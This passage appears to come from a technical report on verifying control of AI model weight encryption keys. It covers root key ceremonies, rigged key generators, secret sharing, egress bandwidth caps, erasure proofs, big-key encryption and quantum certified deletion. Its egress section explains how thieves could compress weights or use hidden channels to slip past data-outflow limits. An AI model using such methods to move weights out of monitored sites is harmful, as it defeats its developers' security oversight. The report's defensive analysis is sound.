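At least one of the Culpeper pair must also have held the abandoned KSK-2023. IANA generated that key at Culpeper in April 2023, after destroying modules 1 to 4 there and seven months before introducing 7E and 8E, so only 5E and 6E were available. The El Segundo pair probably received the key in July 2023, when staff copied it there.

So destroying the four modules reduced the number of copies but eliminated neither key. ICANN's planning paper schedules the destruction of both keys and the remaining Keypers for 2027. Module 8E was still in use on 12 November 2026, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026). This is unsurprising, because KSK-2017 has one task left, signing the notice of its own revocation, which the rules for automatic updates require a root key to do itself.

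A surviving copy of a retired root key can still do some harm. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5 per cent of reporting resolvers still listed KSK-2010, which IANA had revoked in 2019. Someone with a copy of that key might be able to deceive those resolvers, much as an old content key still opens files encrypted with it.

Witnesses can see that IANA destroys a particular device, but they may see less of what happens to the pieces. Duero (2018) explained in *Destroying HSMs* that staff put the broken parts of two modules in one bag with other internal parts and took it back to ICANN. The file names of the two Culpeper certificates from 2026 are dated 1 May, the day after the ceremony. If the final destruction took place that day, a suspicious verifier would ask who had the memory chips overnight. Pavez described a similar sequence for the Lunas, in which staff delete the key, dismantle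 the module at a ceremony and shred it afterwards.

### The history attached to a key

An HSM can keep a limited record of a key's past. ICANN required its new model to support PKCS#11, a widely used standard for the commands that programs send to such devices. The standard gives each secret or private key a set of true-or-false attributes, four of which matter to an inspector:

- *CKA_LOCAL* is true only if the device generated the key, or copied it internally from one that it had generated.
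- *CKA_EXTRACTABLE* is true if the device may export the key in encrypted form. A user can switch this permission off but not on again.
- *CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE* is true only if that permission has been off for the key's whole life.
- *CKA_ALWAYS_SENSITIVE* is true only if the device has never been free to reveal the key in readable form.

The device itself sets the three attributes that describe a key's past. If a key came from the holder's laptop, all three are false, however strictly the holder protects it afterward. A key for which all three are true has never existed in readable form outside the device, as far as the device can detect.

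This does not prove that there is only one copy. "Extractable" refers to the standard's export command, and manufacturers add backup functions that work differently. A Luna can clone a key that cannot be exported, provided the receiving module has the same domain credentials. An inspector who reads "never extractable" as "never copied" could therefore miss copies in backup modules.

Firmware can also be altered to report false attributes, and someone can open the casing and read the memory without changing the attributes. An ordinary PKCS#11 reply is unsigned, so a verifier who reads it on the holder's laptop has to trust the laptop. Some HSMs can include a key's attributes in a signed attestation, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the laptop but still has to trust the manufacturer.

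The casing became a point of dispute when IANA replaced the Keyper with the Luna. The Keyper was rated Level 4, the highest of four US government security levels, and could detect an intrusion and erase its keys even when switched off. The Luna is a Level 3 device. Michael StJohns, a participant on ICANN's mailing list, objected that an attacker with enough money might still recover the key from a broken module. Pavez confirmed that an unpowered Luna cannot wipe its storage. ICANN argues in its planning paper that the battery needed for constant monitoring can itself fail, and that its response to a break-in would be the same with either level. That is sensible for an operator that would notice the break-in and replace the key, but it gives little assurance to a verifier who suspects the operator.

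### When nobody needs to keep a copy

Counting stored copies is no use if someone can calculate the key again, as malicious software might have allowed in the Zcash ceremony. An HSM's manufacturer could build the same trick into the device by generating each key as

key = F(manufacturer's secret, serial number, counter),

where F is a function that scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that the result looks random. The keys would pass every statistical test, and the device would correctly report that it had generated them itself. But anyone who knew the manufacturer's secret could recompute any key from the serial number and a few guesses at the counter. Inspectors could then account for every module, backup and smartcard without finding anything wrong.

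Weak generation has happened by accident in certified hardware. In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues disclosed a flaw called ROCA in a software library used in Infineon's security chips. An RSA key, the type used at the DNS root, depends on two secret prime numbers. To find primes quickly, the library considered only numbers of the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M).

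M is a product of small primes and is the same for every key of a given length. For a 2048-bit key, k and a together have about 308 bits of randomness, while a properly chosen prime has about 1,000. Even 308 bits is far too many to guess, but the known structure let the researchers use a mathematical shortcut to factor the public key. They estimated that factoring a 2048-bit key would take at most about 140 years on one processor core, so a thousand cores could finish in about seven weeks.

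The flaw was easy to detect once people knew about it. Powers of 65537 leave only two remainders when divided by 11 (1 and 10) and three when divided by 37 (1, 10 and 26). The public number in an RSA key is the product of the two primes, so in a flawed key it has the same restriction. About one sound key in 60 would match both patterns by chance, and further tests make a false alarm practically impossible. Yet the library had been in use for at least five years and had passed security certification. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on more than 700,000 identity cards.

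Outsiders can run the same test on the root key because its public half is available to everyone, but a content key has no public half. An inspector would have to see the content key itself to look for a pattern in it, and even then would not see a well-made one.

Someone could also weaken a generator on purpose. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator standardised by NIST, could contain a back door. Whoever chose two of its constants could know a hidden relation between them and use it to predict all later output from about 32 bytes. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after press reports that the US National Security Agency had promoted it because it allowed a back door.

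Nobody has published evidence of a rigged generator in either model that IANA has used, but cameras in the ceremony room could not reveal one. According to ICANN's staff, even the Luna signing and backup modules look identical and differ only in their firmware. Buying from one manufacturer also exposes the whole system to the same risk. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) announced that Verisign would move its working key to Thales hardware as well. Both keys had previously depended on the maker of the Keyper.

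### What a rival state would demand

The root key ceremonies have a great advantage over any attempt to account for weights, because a key can be generated in a single device, at a known time, in front of witnesses. Weights are produced over months of training, and engineers can read them throughout. They have no comparable witnessed origin, and a ceremony for the content key would not give them one.

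The root key is also more like a wrapping key than a content key. IANA can leave its HSMs in a safe for most of the year because Verisign does the daily signing with another key. Similarly, inspectors could meet four times a year to wrap a content key for every listed AI chip. At 100 chips a second, an HSM could do this for 10,000 chips in under two minutes. But the content key would then be in use in thousands of chips, with the risks that brings.

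Even for the wrapping key, a rival state would find that IANA's present arrangements require too much trust. It would most likely demand a share in supplying the randomness, as in a joint Zcash-style ceremony, and a test that the HSM really uses it. Suppose each side supplies 100 secret random strings. The HSM combines each string from one side with one from the other to make 100 keys, and publishes a hash of each key. The inspectors then pick 99 keys at random, both sides reveal the strings used to make them, and everyone checks the hashes. An HSM that had substituted one key of its own would have a 1 in 100 chance of escaping detection. This test would catch a rigged generator, but not an HSM that combined the strings correctly and leaked the result later.

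The rival would therefore also want a say over the hardware. It could buy a large batch of HSMs, have its own laboratory dismantle a random sample, and use the rest. If the maker had rigged them all, every dismantled device would contain the evidence, but the laboratory might miss it, given Cankaya's doubts about finding sabotage in complex chips. Splitting the wrapping key between two HSMs, each made by a company that one of the states trusts, would be more robust. Unwrapping a content key would then require both HSMs, and neither maker could recompute the whole wrapping key alone.

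The officers would have to change as well. Volunteers from the technical community may reassure the public, but a government would want its own people among the officers whose credentials are needed to operate the HSM, and they would take those credentials home after each ceremony. Both of IANA's sites are in the United States. A rival would probably insist on a site in a third country, or on its own guards, seals and cameras beside the host's. These would have to stay in place for the three months between ceremonies, when the host would otherwise be alone with the devices. The rival would also want HSMs that erase their keys when someone opens them.

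The two states would also have to agree beforehand on what to do if the inspectors cannot come. IANA could change its rules for the pandemic because most people trusted its motives. If a host state announced that illness or a border closure prevented a visit, its rival could not tell a real emergency from an excuse. The safest rule would be to leave the HSMs sealed until the inspectors returned, even if newly installed chips had to wait for the model.

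## The cryptographers' election that lost a key

Strict limits on copying a key make it harder to steal but easier to lose. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the leading academic conferences on cryptography, had to void its election because one person lost a key.

IACR members were choosing three directors and four officers through Helios, an online system that encrypts each ballot and adds up the votes without decrypting them one by one (IACR, 2025). The three members of the election committee acted as trustees and each generated a private key. Decrypting the totals required all three keys. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's announcement, which says this rule was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding. But one trustee "irretrievably lost" a key, so the other two could not decrypt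 the totals.

In *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, Schneier (2025) names the trustee as Moti Yung, a well-known cryptographer. NDTV reported that Yung resigned as a trustee and that the association scheduled a new vote for 21 November to 20 December. This time two of the three keys would be enough. Turner adds that the association promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Ben Adida, who created Helios, told the New York Times that managing secret keys is the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers" (quoted in Newser's *Cryptographers' Secret Vote Has One Bizarre Problem*).

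The original rule suited the threat the association had in mind. In *The Helios e-Voting Demo for the IACR*, Haber, Benaloh and Halevi (2010) thought outsiders were unlikely to go to great lengths to attack such an election. They worried more about insiders, who run the association's servers and may also be candidates.

### Sharing a secret on a straight line

It takes two points to determine a straight line. In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir used this fact to divide a secret among several people. Suppose the secret is 6. A dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 6 + 4x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. The dealer gives Alice the height at x = 1, which is 10, Bob the height at x = 2, which is 14, and Carol the height at x = 3, which is 18. If Carol loses her number, Alice and Bob can still work out from theirs that the line rises by 4 at each step. They subtract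 4 from Alice's 10 and get 6.

With ordinary whole numbers, a single share reveals something about the secret. Bob knows that 14 is the secret plus twice the slope, so the secret must be even. Real systems avoid this by using remainders after division by a large prime. With the prime 11, the three shares become 10, 3 and 7. Bob's 3 now fits every possible secret from 0 to 10, each with a different slope, so he learns nothing. Alice and Bob can still recover the secret together. Doubling her share and subtracting his gives 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, which leaves a remainder of 6.

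A rule that requires three shares uses a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds use more complicated curves. For a 256-bit content key, each share is about as long as the key.

A two-of-three rule is also possible without this arithmetic. In *REACTIVE*, a paper on election trustees, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira imagine three trustees sitting around a table. Each generates a key and gives a copy to the neighbour on the left. Decryption needs all three keys, but any two trustees hold all three between them. This could have helped the IACR, since the version of Helios it used had no built-in threshold option, according to *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

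Shamir's dealer knows the secret and could write it down. Trustees can do without a dealer if each draws a line and gives the others points on it, because the sums of those points lie on a new line that nobody has seen in full. But Benaloh and colleagues show that one published version of this procedure fails if too many trustees are dishonest. In their example, two dishonest trustees out of three arrange for the combined key to be one they already know, while the public record looks normal. Requiring each trustee to prove that they know their own part prevents this.

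### Loss against leakage

A 2 per cent chance that a given trustee loses a share is a reasonable guess. *IACR 2010 Election Report* (Benaloh, Quisquater and Vaudenay, 2010) describes the IACR's first real election using Helios, which had a committee of three. If the IACR has held one election a year since then, always with three trustees, its trustees have held 48 shares and publicly lost one. A single loss is weak evidence, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

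Under a three-of-three rule, one loss is enough to make the secret unrecoverable:

1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 5.9 per cent.

Under a two-of-three rule, at least two trustees have to lose their shares:

3 × 0.02^2 × 0.98 + 0.02^3 ≈ 0.12 per cent.

If each trustee also has a 2 per cent chance of being corrupt, all three are corrupt in 0.02^3, or 0.0008 per cent, of cases, and at least two in 0.12 per cent. Moving from three-of-three to two-of-three therefore makes loss about 50 times less likely and exposure about 150 times more likely.

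| Arrangement | Chance that the secret is lost | Chance that the secret is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One person keeps the whole key | 2% | 2% |
| Three of three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Three of three, with a second person keeping a copy of each share | 0.12% | 0.006% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.008% |

heise online's *WTF* describes the IACR's new rule as a slight weakening of its security. Readers commenting on Schneier's post objected that it allows exactly the collusion between two trustees that the old rule was meant to prevent. One of them suggested three-of-five, which beats two-of-three on both risks but needs two more reliable people.

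Keeping a copy of every share carries the same risk of loss as a two-of-three scheme, but the risk of exposure is about 20 times lower because a thief still needs all three shares. An owner who wants to protect a key from both loss and exposure therefore has good reason to make more copies.

As in the Zcash ceremony, these figures hold only if the trustees fail independently. If the holder's own employees have enough shares, the holder can rebuild the key at any time.

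### Why an honest owner keeps spares

The IACR could repeat its vote within weeks, but an AI developer that lost its only content key might have to train the model again. For a model worth $2 billion, a 5.9 per cent chance of loss costs about $118 million on average, and a 0.12 per cent chance costs about $2.4 million. A spare copy of the key costs no more than a sheet of paper. Under a rule of "no further copies", an honest owner would therefore have to accept a large risk that is almost free to remove.

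Election organisers have already kept spare copies of secret keys. Benaloh and colleagues describe an election at UCLouvain, a Belgian university, where trustees generated their keys on laptops without hard disks or network connections but saved copies on USB sticks. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, organisers used a threshold scheme that could tolerate a lost share, and each trustee's device required that person's fingerprint. The organisers still exported the keys to thumb drives, which they stored in the same safe as the devices, under the election administrator's control.

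Their motive need not have been sinister. If a volunteer loses a key and the count fails, the public is likely to blame the organiser, who therefore has a strong incentive to obtain copies of all the keys. But an organiser with all the keys can read every vote, whatever the reason for collecting them.

Weights create less of this pressure because a working model already exists in many copies. A company with 200 copies of the encrypted weights can lose 199 and replace them from the last one, so a ban on extra copies adds little risk. If it loses the only content key, all 200 files become useless. The loss may not be final if the model is running, because the chips hold readable weights in memory and could encrypt them under a new key. The danger is greatest for a model in storage, or when a power cut empties the chips' memory.

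A verifier who finds a secret spare key learns less from it if honest owners keep them too. Suppose a treaty bans all spare keys, but half of honest owners secretly keep one, as do 90 per cent of owners who plan to run a hidden model. Finding an undeclared key multiplies the odds that its owner plans to run a hidden model by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the treaty allows declared spares, perhaps only 5 per cent of honest owners would still keep a secret one, and the same discovery would multiply the odds by 18.

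But declared spares also give a dishonest holder chances to make hidden copies. Anyone who handles the readable key while making one authorised copy can make a second at the same time. The holder may also copy the authorised spare later, before handing it over for destruction.

### Spares that neither side can use alone

The two sides could keep a declared spare in a container that both have sealed. The verifier could tell from a broken seal that someone had reached the spare, but an intact seal would not rule out a copy made before the container was closed. The HSM should therefore wrap the spare before exporting it, using a wrapping key that neither side can use alone.

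Giving shares to opposing parties makes collusion less likely, but it also lets a party destroy the model by claiming to have lost its share. The IACR accepted its trustee's loss as an honest mistake. A state whose rival reported a similar accident could not tell whether the rival had lost the share, destroyed it on purpose or kept it.

Both dangers are smaller if an HSM first splits the key into two random-looking strings, both of which are needed to rebuild it. The holder receives one string. The HSM divides the other into three shares, one each for the rival and two neutral states, and any two shares can rebuild that string. The holder then needs help from two of the three outsiders to decrypt anything. The rival cannot block decryption alone, and the outsiders cannot read the model without the holder. The holder can also back up its own string as often as it likes, and the verifier does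 not need to count those copies as long as the holder never obtains two of the outsiders' shares.

The outsiders would also need to act independently. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees seldom have the expertise to check their equipment and often just press the buttons they are told to. Switzerland's postal service runs its four key-holding machines on four different operating systems, but all four appear to be under its own authority.

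Trustees can also make a missing share useless by changing the others, as in the earlier wrapping-key example. In the straight-line example with the prime 11, Alice and Bob could add the line y = 5x, which is zero at x = 0. Alice's 10 becomes 4 and Bob's 3 becomes 2. These still give the secret, 2 × 4 − 2 = 6, but Carol's missing 7 no longer recovers it with either new share. But Carol's 7 still works with Alice's old 10, so Alice must delete the old number, and she cannot prove that she has. Benaloh and colleagues suggest giving the shares to protected hardware that attests to each deletion, which means trusting the hardware instead of Alice.

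If every spare fails, the owner can retrain the model, though this takes months and thousands of chips and will not produce exactly the same weights. A treaty that limits training would need an exception for such accidents. A dishonest owner could exploit that exception by falsely reporting a loss, training a new model and keeping the old one.

### Decrypting without assembling the key

To recover a key with Shamir's method, Alice and Bob have to combine their shares on some machine. Whoever controls that machine can copy the whole key and then use it without either of them.

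Threshold decryption avoids this step too, but unlike the method Alice, Bob and Carol used with the toy wrapping key in the Zcash example, it needs only some of the shares. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) describe it as encryption that a set number of parties can undo together, while any smaller group learns nothing about the contents. In the toy example, the private wrapping key was the exponent 6 and the wrapped content key was the pair of numbers 16 and 17. This time Alice and Bob have the shares 10 and 3 from the straight line, and all results are again remainders after division by 23.

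1. Alice raises 16 to the power of 10 and gets 13.
2. Bob raises 16 to the power of 3 and gets 2.
3. The receiving machine squares Alice's result and divides it by Bob's, which gives 4. This matches the earlier rule of doubling her share and subtracting his.
4. The machine divides 17 by 4 and gets 10, the content key.

Neither Alice nor Bob has revealed a share, and Carol was not needed. The receiving machine gets one content key, but not the wrapping key that could decrypt others.

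This is quick for a 32-byte content key but slow for the weights themselves. A terabyte contains about 31 billion blocks of 32 bytes. A trustee processing 10,000 blocks a second would need 36 days and would have to send back about a terabyte of partial results.

The trustees could instead encrypt the weights with AES, the standard fast cipher, and decrypt them in a joint calculation without assembling the content key. With a 256-bit key, AES applies 224 small substitutions to each 16-byte block. In a compact design, each substitution takes 32 single-bit multiplications. In an efficient three-party protocol, each party sends about one bit per multiplication, or about 896 bytes for every 16 bytes of weights. For a one-terabyte model, each party would have to send about 56 terabytes, which would take about half a day at 10 gigabits a second. Protection against parties who cheat in the calculation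 would add further overhead.

Both methods hide the key, but neither protects the readable weights once they reach the receiving machine.

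## Big-key encryption, which makes the key as bulky as the weights

Threshold sharing divides control of a key, but each share is about as short as the key, so a share is just as easy to smuggle out of a monitored site. Some cryptographers have proposed making the key so long that a thief would struggle to move it. If this worked for AI models, a verifier could apply the same size-based checks to the key as to the weights.

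### Limits on outgoing data

The simplest size-based check is a cap on the data leaving a site. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. Unusual outgoing traffic can reveal an attempted theft, which security systems can then block. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who controlled much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out before being caught.

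Copying a one-terabyte model out over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours. Even if an operator slowed that connection to one bit per second, someone could still copy out a 256-bit content key in just over four minutes.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends enforcing the cap on outgoing data in hardware, so that it holds even if the monitoring software misses a theft. The guidance assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where it is not. A content key is too small to meet this condition. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. That is only 1 per cent of a one-terabyte model, but it is enough to hold more than 300 million content keys.

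Compression can help both defenders and thieves. *Haiku to Opus* points out that text usually compresses much better than weights, so a defender can compress a model's answers and lower the cap. It suggests letting a weaker model write the full text, with the most capable models sending only a limited number of bits in answer to its questions. A thief can also compress the weights. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that about one bit per parameter is likely feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. A trillion-parameter model would then shrink to 125 gigabytes and take under three hours to copy out.

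### Proofs that a memory is full

An inspector can also try to leave no room for a hidden file. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed such a test for small devices such as wireless sensors:

1. The verifier sends enough random data to fill all of the device's writable memory.
2. The device calculates a checksum of the data, using the last bits it received as a key for the calculation, and returns the result.
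3. The verifier repeats the calculation and compares the two checksums.

The device cannot calculate the checksum while the data is arriving, because the checksum key comes last. It also cannot compress the data to save space, because the data is random. A correct checksum therefore shows that the device has overwritten whatever it held before, provided nobody has added memory to it and it gets no outside help.

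For weights, the test could be useful on a server with a known amount of storage. At 10 gigabits a second, a verifier could fill a terabyte with random data in about 13 minutes, leaving no room for a hidden model. A hidden key is much harder to erase. Perito and Tsudik's basic program needed 200 bytes of working memory, which it could not fill with random data while running. Those 200 bytes could hold six content keys, although Perito and Tsudik suggest including the working memory in the checksum.

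A verifier that checks only a sample of a device's memory is more likely to find a large hidden item than a small one. In Perito and Tsudik's example, the device has 5,120 blocks of memory and the verifier checks 512. If malicious code occupies 51 blocks, the verifier will detect it with a probability of about 99.4 per cent (the paper prints 99.94, but its formula gives the lower figure). A content key fits in a single block, so the same check would miss it about nine times in ten.

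Another weakness is that a device could forward the random data to an accomplice and return the accomplice's answer. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues counter this by having the verifier ask for randomly chosen blocks in quick succession and reject late replies, so that a distant accomplice cannot answer in time. In one version, the verifier sends only a short seed, from which the device calculates the data that fills its memory. They prove that this version erases all but a small proportion of the memory. That is good enough for weights, but the remaining space might still hold a key. No test of this kind covers a memory card that the holder never presents for inspection.

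### Simmons's hidden channel

Arms-control engineers have faced the problem of very small leaks before. In the late 1970s, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, studied sensors that would let each superpower count the other's missiles without learning which silos held them. The sensors had to authenticate their messages so that the host country could not forge them, and the host had to be able to read the messages to check that they contained no extra information. Simmons discovered that the proposed authentication schemes could still carry a few hidden bits, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand.

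A sender who can choose between several valid messages can use the choice to convey information. If each message has eight valid forms, the choice carries three bits, and 86 messages can carry a whole content key. Recomputing a site's outputs, as Cankaya proposes, can remove some of this freedom, but a busy data centre sends far more than 86 messages. Hiding a terabyte this way would take nearly three trillion messages.

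### A key too long to steal

In 2013 Adi Shamir, who invented the secret-sharing method that uses lines and curves, told a security conference that undetected malware may already be inside a computer but has only a "very, very narrow pipeline to the outside world". He therefore wanted to make small secrets large, so that Coca-Cola's recipe, for example, would fill a terabyte. *IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (Sekar, Döttling and colleagues, 2022) quotes his remarks as a motivation for big-key cryptography.

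Big-key encryption is based on the bounded retrieval model, which assumes a limit on how much information a thief can extract about the key, such as 100 gigabytes from a one-terabyte key. The thief's malware can read the whole key and compute anything from it, as long as the result fits within the limit. The encryption must remain secure after such a leak. It must also read only a small part of the key for each message, because reading the whole terabyte every time would be too slow.

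Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016), in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, meet both requirements with a long random key that sender and recipient share. To encrypt a message, the sender:

1. picks a short random number, R;
2. uses a hash function to turn R into a list of positions in the long key, say 500 of them;
3. reads the bits at those positions;
4. hashes these bits together with R to make an ordinary short key, the session key;
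5. encrypts the message with the session key and sends R along with it.

The recipient uses R to find the same positions and calculate the same session key. A thief who sees R also learns the positions, but has to know or guess all 500 bits.

It is harder than it looks to work out how well a thief could guess. Suppose the key has only seven bits, the malware can send out four, and the thief then has to name the bit at a random position. If the malware sends the first four bits, the thief knows the answer four times in seven and otherwise guesses, so the chance of success is

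4/7 + 3/7 × 1/2 = 11/14, or about 79 per cent.

The malware can do better, because the 128 possible keys divide exactly into 16 groups of eight. Each group contains a central pattern and the seven patterns that differ from it in one bit. Four bits are enough to identify the key's group. The thief then answers with the bit from the central pattern and is right seven times in eight, or 87.5 per cent of the time.

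The subkey prediction lemma of Bellare and colleagues limits what any such trick can achieve. For a very long key and a modest number of positions, *p*, the best chance of guessing every bit is approximately

(1 − e)^p, where −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) = 1 − (fraction leaked),

and e is the smaller of the two solutions. If a tenth of the key has leaked, e is about 0.32, so the cleverest malware gives the thief the equivalent of a 68 per cent chance at each position. Merely copying a tenth of the key would give 55 per cent.

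In the paper's example, a tenth of a one-terabyte key has leaked and each encryption reads 500 positions. The thief's chance of guessing all 500 bits is about 1 in 2^274. The best earlier bound could guarantee only that the chance was no higher than about 1 in 34. By the paper's formula, the chance rises to about 1 in 2^84 if half the key has leaked and to about 1 in 700 if nine tenths has. Reading more positions would restore the security but slow encryption.

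Reading single bits is wasteful because a disk delivers data in blocks of at least 512 bytes. Bellare and Dai (2017), in *Defending Against Key Exfiltration*, extended the lemma so that the session key could draw on every bit in each block. For a 100-gigabyte key of which 10 gigabytes have leaked, this reduced the number of reads needed for 128-bit security from 271 to 43. The computer has to hash about 22 kilobytes instead of 271 bits, but the extra hashing takes less time than the disk reads it avoids. They also worked on a login scheme in which a user carries the long key on a USB stick. Infected computers would have trouble copying enough of it to impersonate the user, even after many logins.

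### Encrypting a model with a long key

Using this method on weights creates a problem at the fourth step. If the holder encrypts the whole model with one session key, a thief needs only that 32-byte key. Bellare and Dai warn of a similar mistake, in which a program hashes a long key into one short key and malware sends out the hash.

The holder can reduce this risk by dividing the weights into pieces and using a different session key for each. With one-megabyte pieces, a one-terabyte model needs a million session keys, which take up 32 megabytes. Finding each key takes 43 disk reads, so at a million reads a second, finding them all takes 43 seconds. With four-kilobyte pieces, the session keys take up 8 gigabytes, still less than a hundredth of the long key, but the reading takes about three hours.

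A one-time pad uses no session keys. The holder combines each bit of the weights with a different bit of a random key as long as the model. A thief who obtains the encrypted file and a tenth of the key can read only a tenth of the weights. The machine has to read the entire key whenever it loads the model, and the holder needs a fresh terabyte of key to encrypt a new version.

Long keys are also inconvenient to distribute. Sekar and colleagues note that every device that decrypts messages must carry the whole key, since nobody knows in advance which parts a message will need. This wastes storage, and losing one device exposes the whole key. They propose keeping the long key in one place and deriving short keys from it for particular purposes. But a leak that is small compared with the long key can still contain many of these short keys. Their definition of security therefore requires only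 that a leak break no more short keys than the number of bits leaked.

### Encrypted files that cannot be abridged

Incompressible encryption relies on a bulky encrypted file instead of a bulky key, so the attacker's difficulty is storing the file rather than stealing the key. *Incompressible Functional Encryption* traces the idea to Stefan Dziembowski's 2006 proposal to treat long-term storage as the resource an attacker lacks. Koppula, Kumar and colleagues, in *Incompressible Encryption Beyond CPA/CCA Security*, describe it as protecting against an attacker who has the entire secret key but can store only part of the encrypted file.

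With ordinary encryption, a thief who keeps the first tenth of an encrypted file can usually read the first tenth of its contents once the key leaks. If the file holds a model, the thief might instead keep the most informative bit or two of each parameter, much like compressing readable weights. Guan, Wichs and Zhandry (2022) set a stricter standard in *Incompressible Cryptography*, under which anyone who stores much less than the whole encrypted file should learn nothing about its contents, even after the key leaks.

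Their basic method could wrap a 32-byte content key in a terabyte of data. The wrapped key would consist of three parts:

- a terabyte of random data;
- a short encrypted instruction for boiling that data down to a 32-byte mask;
- the content key, combined with the mask.

Someone with the private key can read the instruction, calculate the mask and recover the content key, but they cannot calculate the mask if they have thrown away half the random data. Honest users do not need to store the terabyte, because they can process it as it arrives. Branco, Döttling and Dujmović note that the protection works even if an attacker forgets only a small fraction of the file, but that the files must be very large.

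Using this method on a one-terabyte model would add a great deal of random data to an already large file. Guan and colleagues have a more compact version whose encrypted file is only slightly larger than the message, but the secret key is at least as long as the message. This version also relies on a form of program obfuscation, one of the strongest assumptions in cryptography.

Researchers have not settled what the attacker should have to store. In *Incompressible Encryption with Everlasting Security*, Yogev and Ben-David (2025) define security against an attacker who has unlimited computing power once the key has leaked. They prove that any sufficiently secure public-key encryption already meets this definition. Because the result is so general, they doubt whether the definition captures the efficiency people want, and they propose a new measure based on storage. Their university, Bar-Ilan,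 describes the practical concern as an attacker who compresses intercepted messages and waits decades for the key.

For encrypted weights, big-key encryption would help most against an outsider who gradually collects parts of a file. It does little against a storage company that already has the complete file, or a holder who can afford another terabyte disk.

### What a thief and a holder would have to move

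A long key slows a thief who has to send it over a monitored network, but the benefit depends on when the break-in happens. Bellare and colleagues assume the leak occurs before the encryption, so the malware cannot know which positions in the key a later message will use. Malware that is still present when a machine loads the model can look up those positions, calculate the session keys and send those instead.

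The table shows how long it takes to move different secrets for a one-terabyte model, assuming one byte per parameter. Cankaya thinks hidden channels can be limited to the slower speed.

| What leaves the site | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable weights | 1 TB | 22 hours | About 250 years |
| Weights compressed to one bit per parameter | 125 GB | 2.8 hours | About 32 years |
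| Long random key | 1 TB | 22 hours | About 250 years |
| Session keys for one-megabyte pieces | 32 MB | 2.6 seconds | 3 days |
| One session key, or a seed for the long key | 32 bytes | A few millionths of a second | A quarter of a second |

A dishonest holder can choose the last row from the start by generating the long key from a short seed. Standard programs can stretch a 32-byte seed into a terabyte that no known test can distinguish from random data. The holder can present this as the long key, let inspectors count every copy, and later rebuild it within minutes from a written note of the seed. A rigged HSM uses the same trick, except that the manufacturer has the secret instead of the holder. Bellare and colleagues assume trusted randomness and trusted encryption software, so their proofs don't cover a dishonest holder.

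The verifier can prevent this by contributing a terabyte of its own secret random data, as in the joint ceremony for a short content key, so that the resulting key has no short description the holder could keep instead. There are far fewer short descriptions than long keys, so the chance that a random key can be shortened by even 100 bits with a method fixed in advance is at most 1 in 2^100. But the verifier must not save time by generating its data from a seed as well, since anyone who obtained both seeds could rebuild the key. A random-number generator producing a gigabit a second would take a little over two hours to make a terabyte, which is short enough for a witnessed ceremony.

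The verifier would also have to control how the key is used. If the holder's own computers read the long key, they can save the session keys or the decrypted weights, or copy the entire key to a memory card. The reading and decryption would therefore have to happen inside protected hardware with access to a terabyte of equally well-protected storage, whereas ordinary HSMs are built for short keys. If that hardware never leaked anything, a 32-byte key generated inside it would be just as safe. The extra length helps only if the hardware leaks slowly and the leak doesn't expose the session keys.

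## Quantum keys whose deletion can be proved

Quantum states are an exception to the rule that copying leaves no trace in the original. Someone who holds a secret stored in single particles can sometimes prove that they have deleted it.

A photon, or particle of light, can carry one bit in its polarisation, the direction in which it vibrates. The sender can encode the bit straight (horizontal for 0, vertical for 1) or diagonally (one diagonal for 0, the other for 1). The receiver must choose whether to measure straight or diagonally. If the bit was encoded straight, measuring straight gives the right bit, but measuring diagonally gives 0 or 1 at random and destroys the original bit.

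The receiver can't get around this by copying the photon and measuring each copy a different way. A diagonal 0 is an equal combination of the two straight states, written (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. A machine that copies straight photons turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the same machine turns a diagonal 0 into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Two true copies would be (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2, which is a different state. This result, the no-cloning theorem, applies only to unknown states, since anyone who knows how the sender prepared a photon can prepare another.

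*Experimental demonstration that qubits can be cloned at will* (2026) reports producing encrypted clones of quantum bits, or qubits, on IBM processors, using up to 154 qubits. This is only an apparent counterexample, because the decryption key works only once and nobody ends up with two readable copies.

### Reading or deleting, but not both

Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this choice between measurements in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*. Suppose a verifier wants to give a holder a secret and later get proof that the holder never read it.

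1. The verifier randomly divides a row of photons into message positions and check positions, and picks a random bit for each.
2. It encodes the message bits straight and the check bits diagonally, then sends the photons without saying which are which.
3. It hashes the message bits into a mask, combines the secret with the mask and a random pad, and sends the result as ordinary data.
4. To let the holder read the secret, the verifier reveals the list of positions and the pad. The holder measures the message positions straight, recalculates the mask and removes both.
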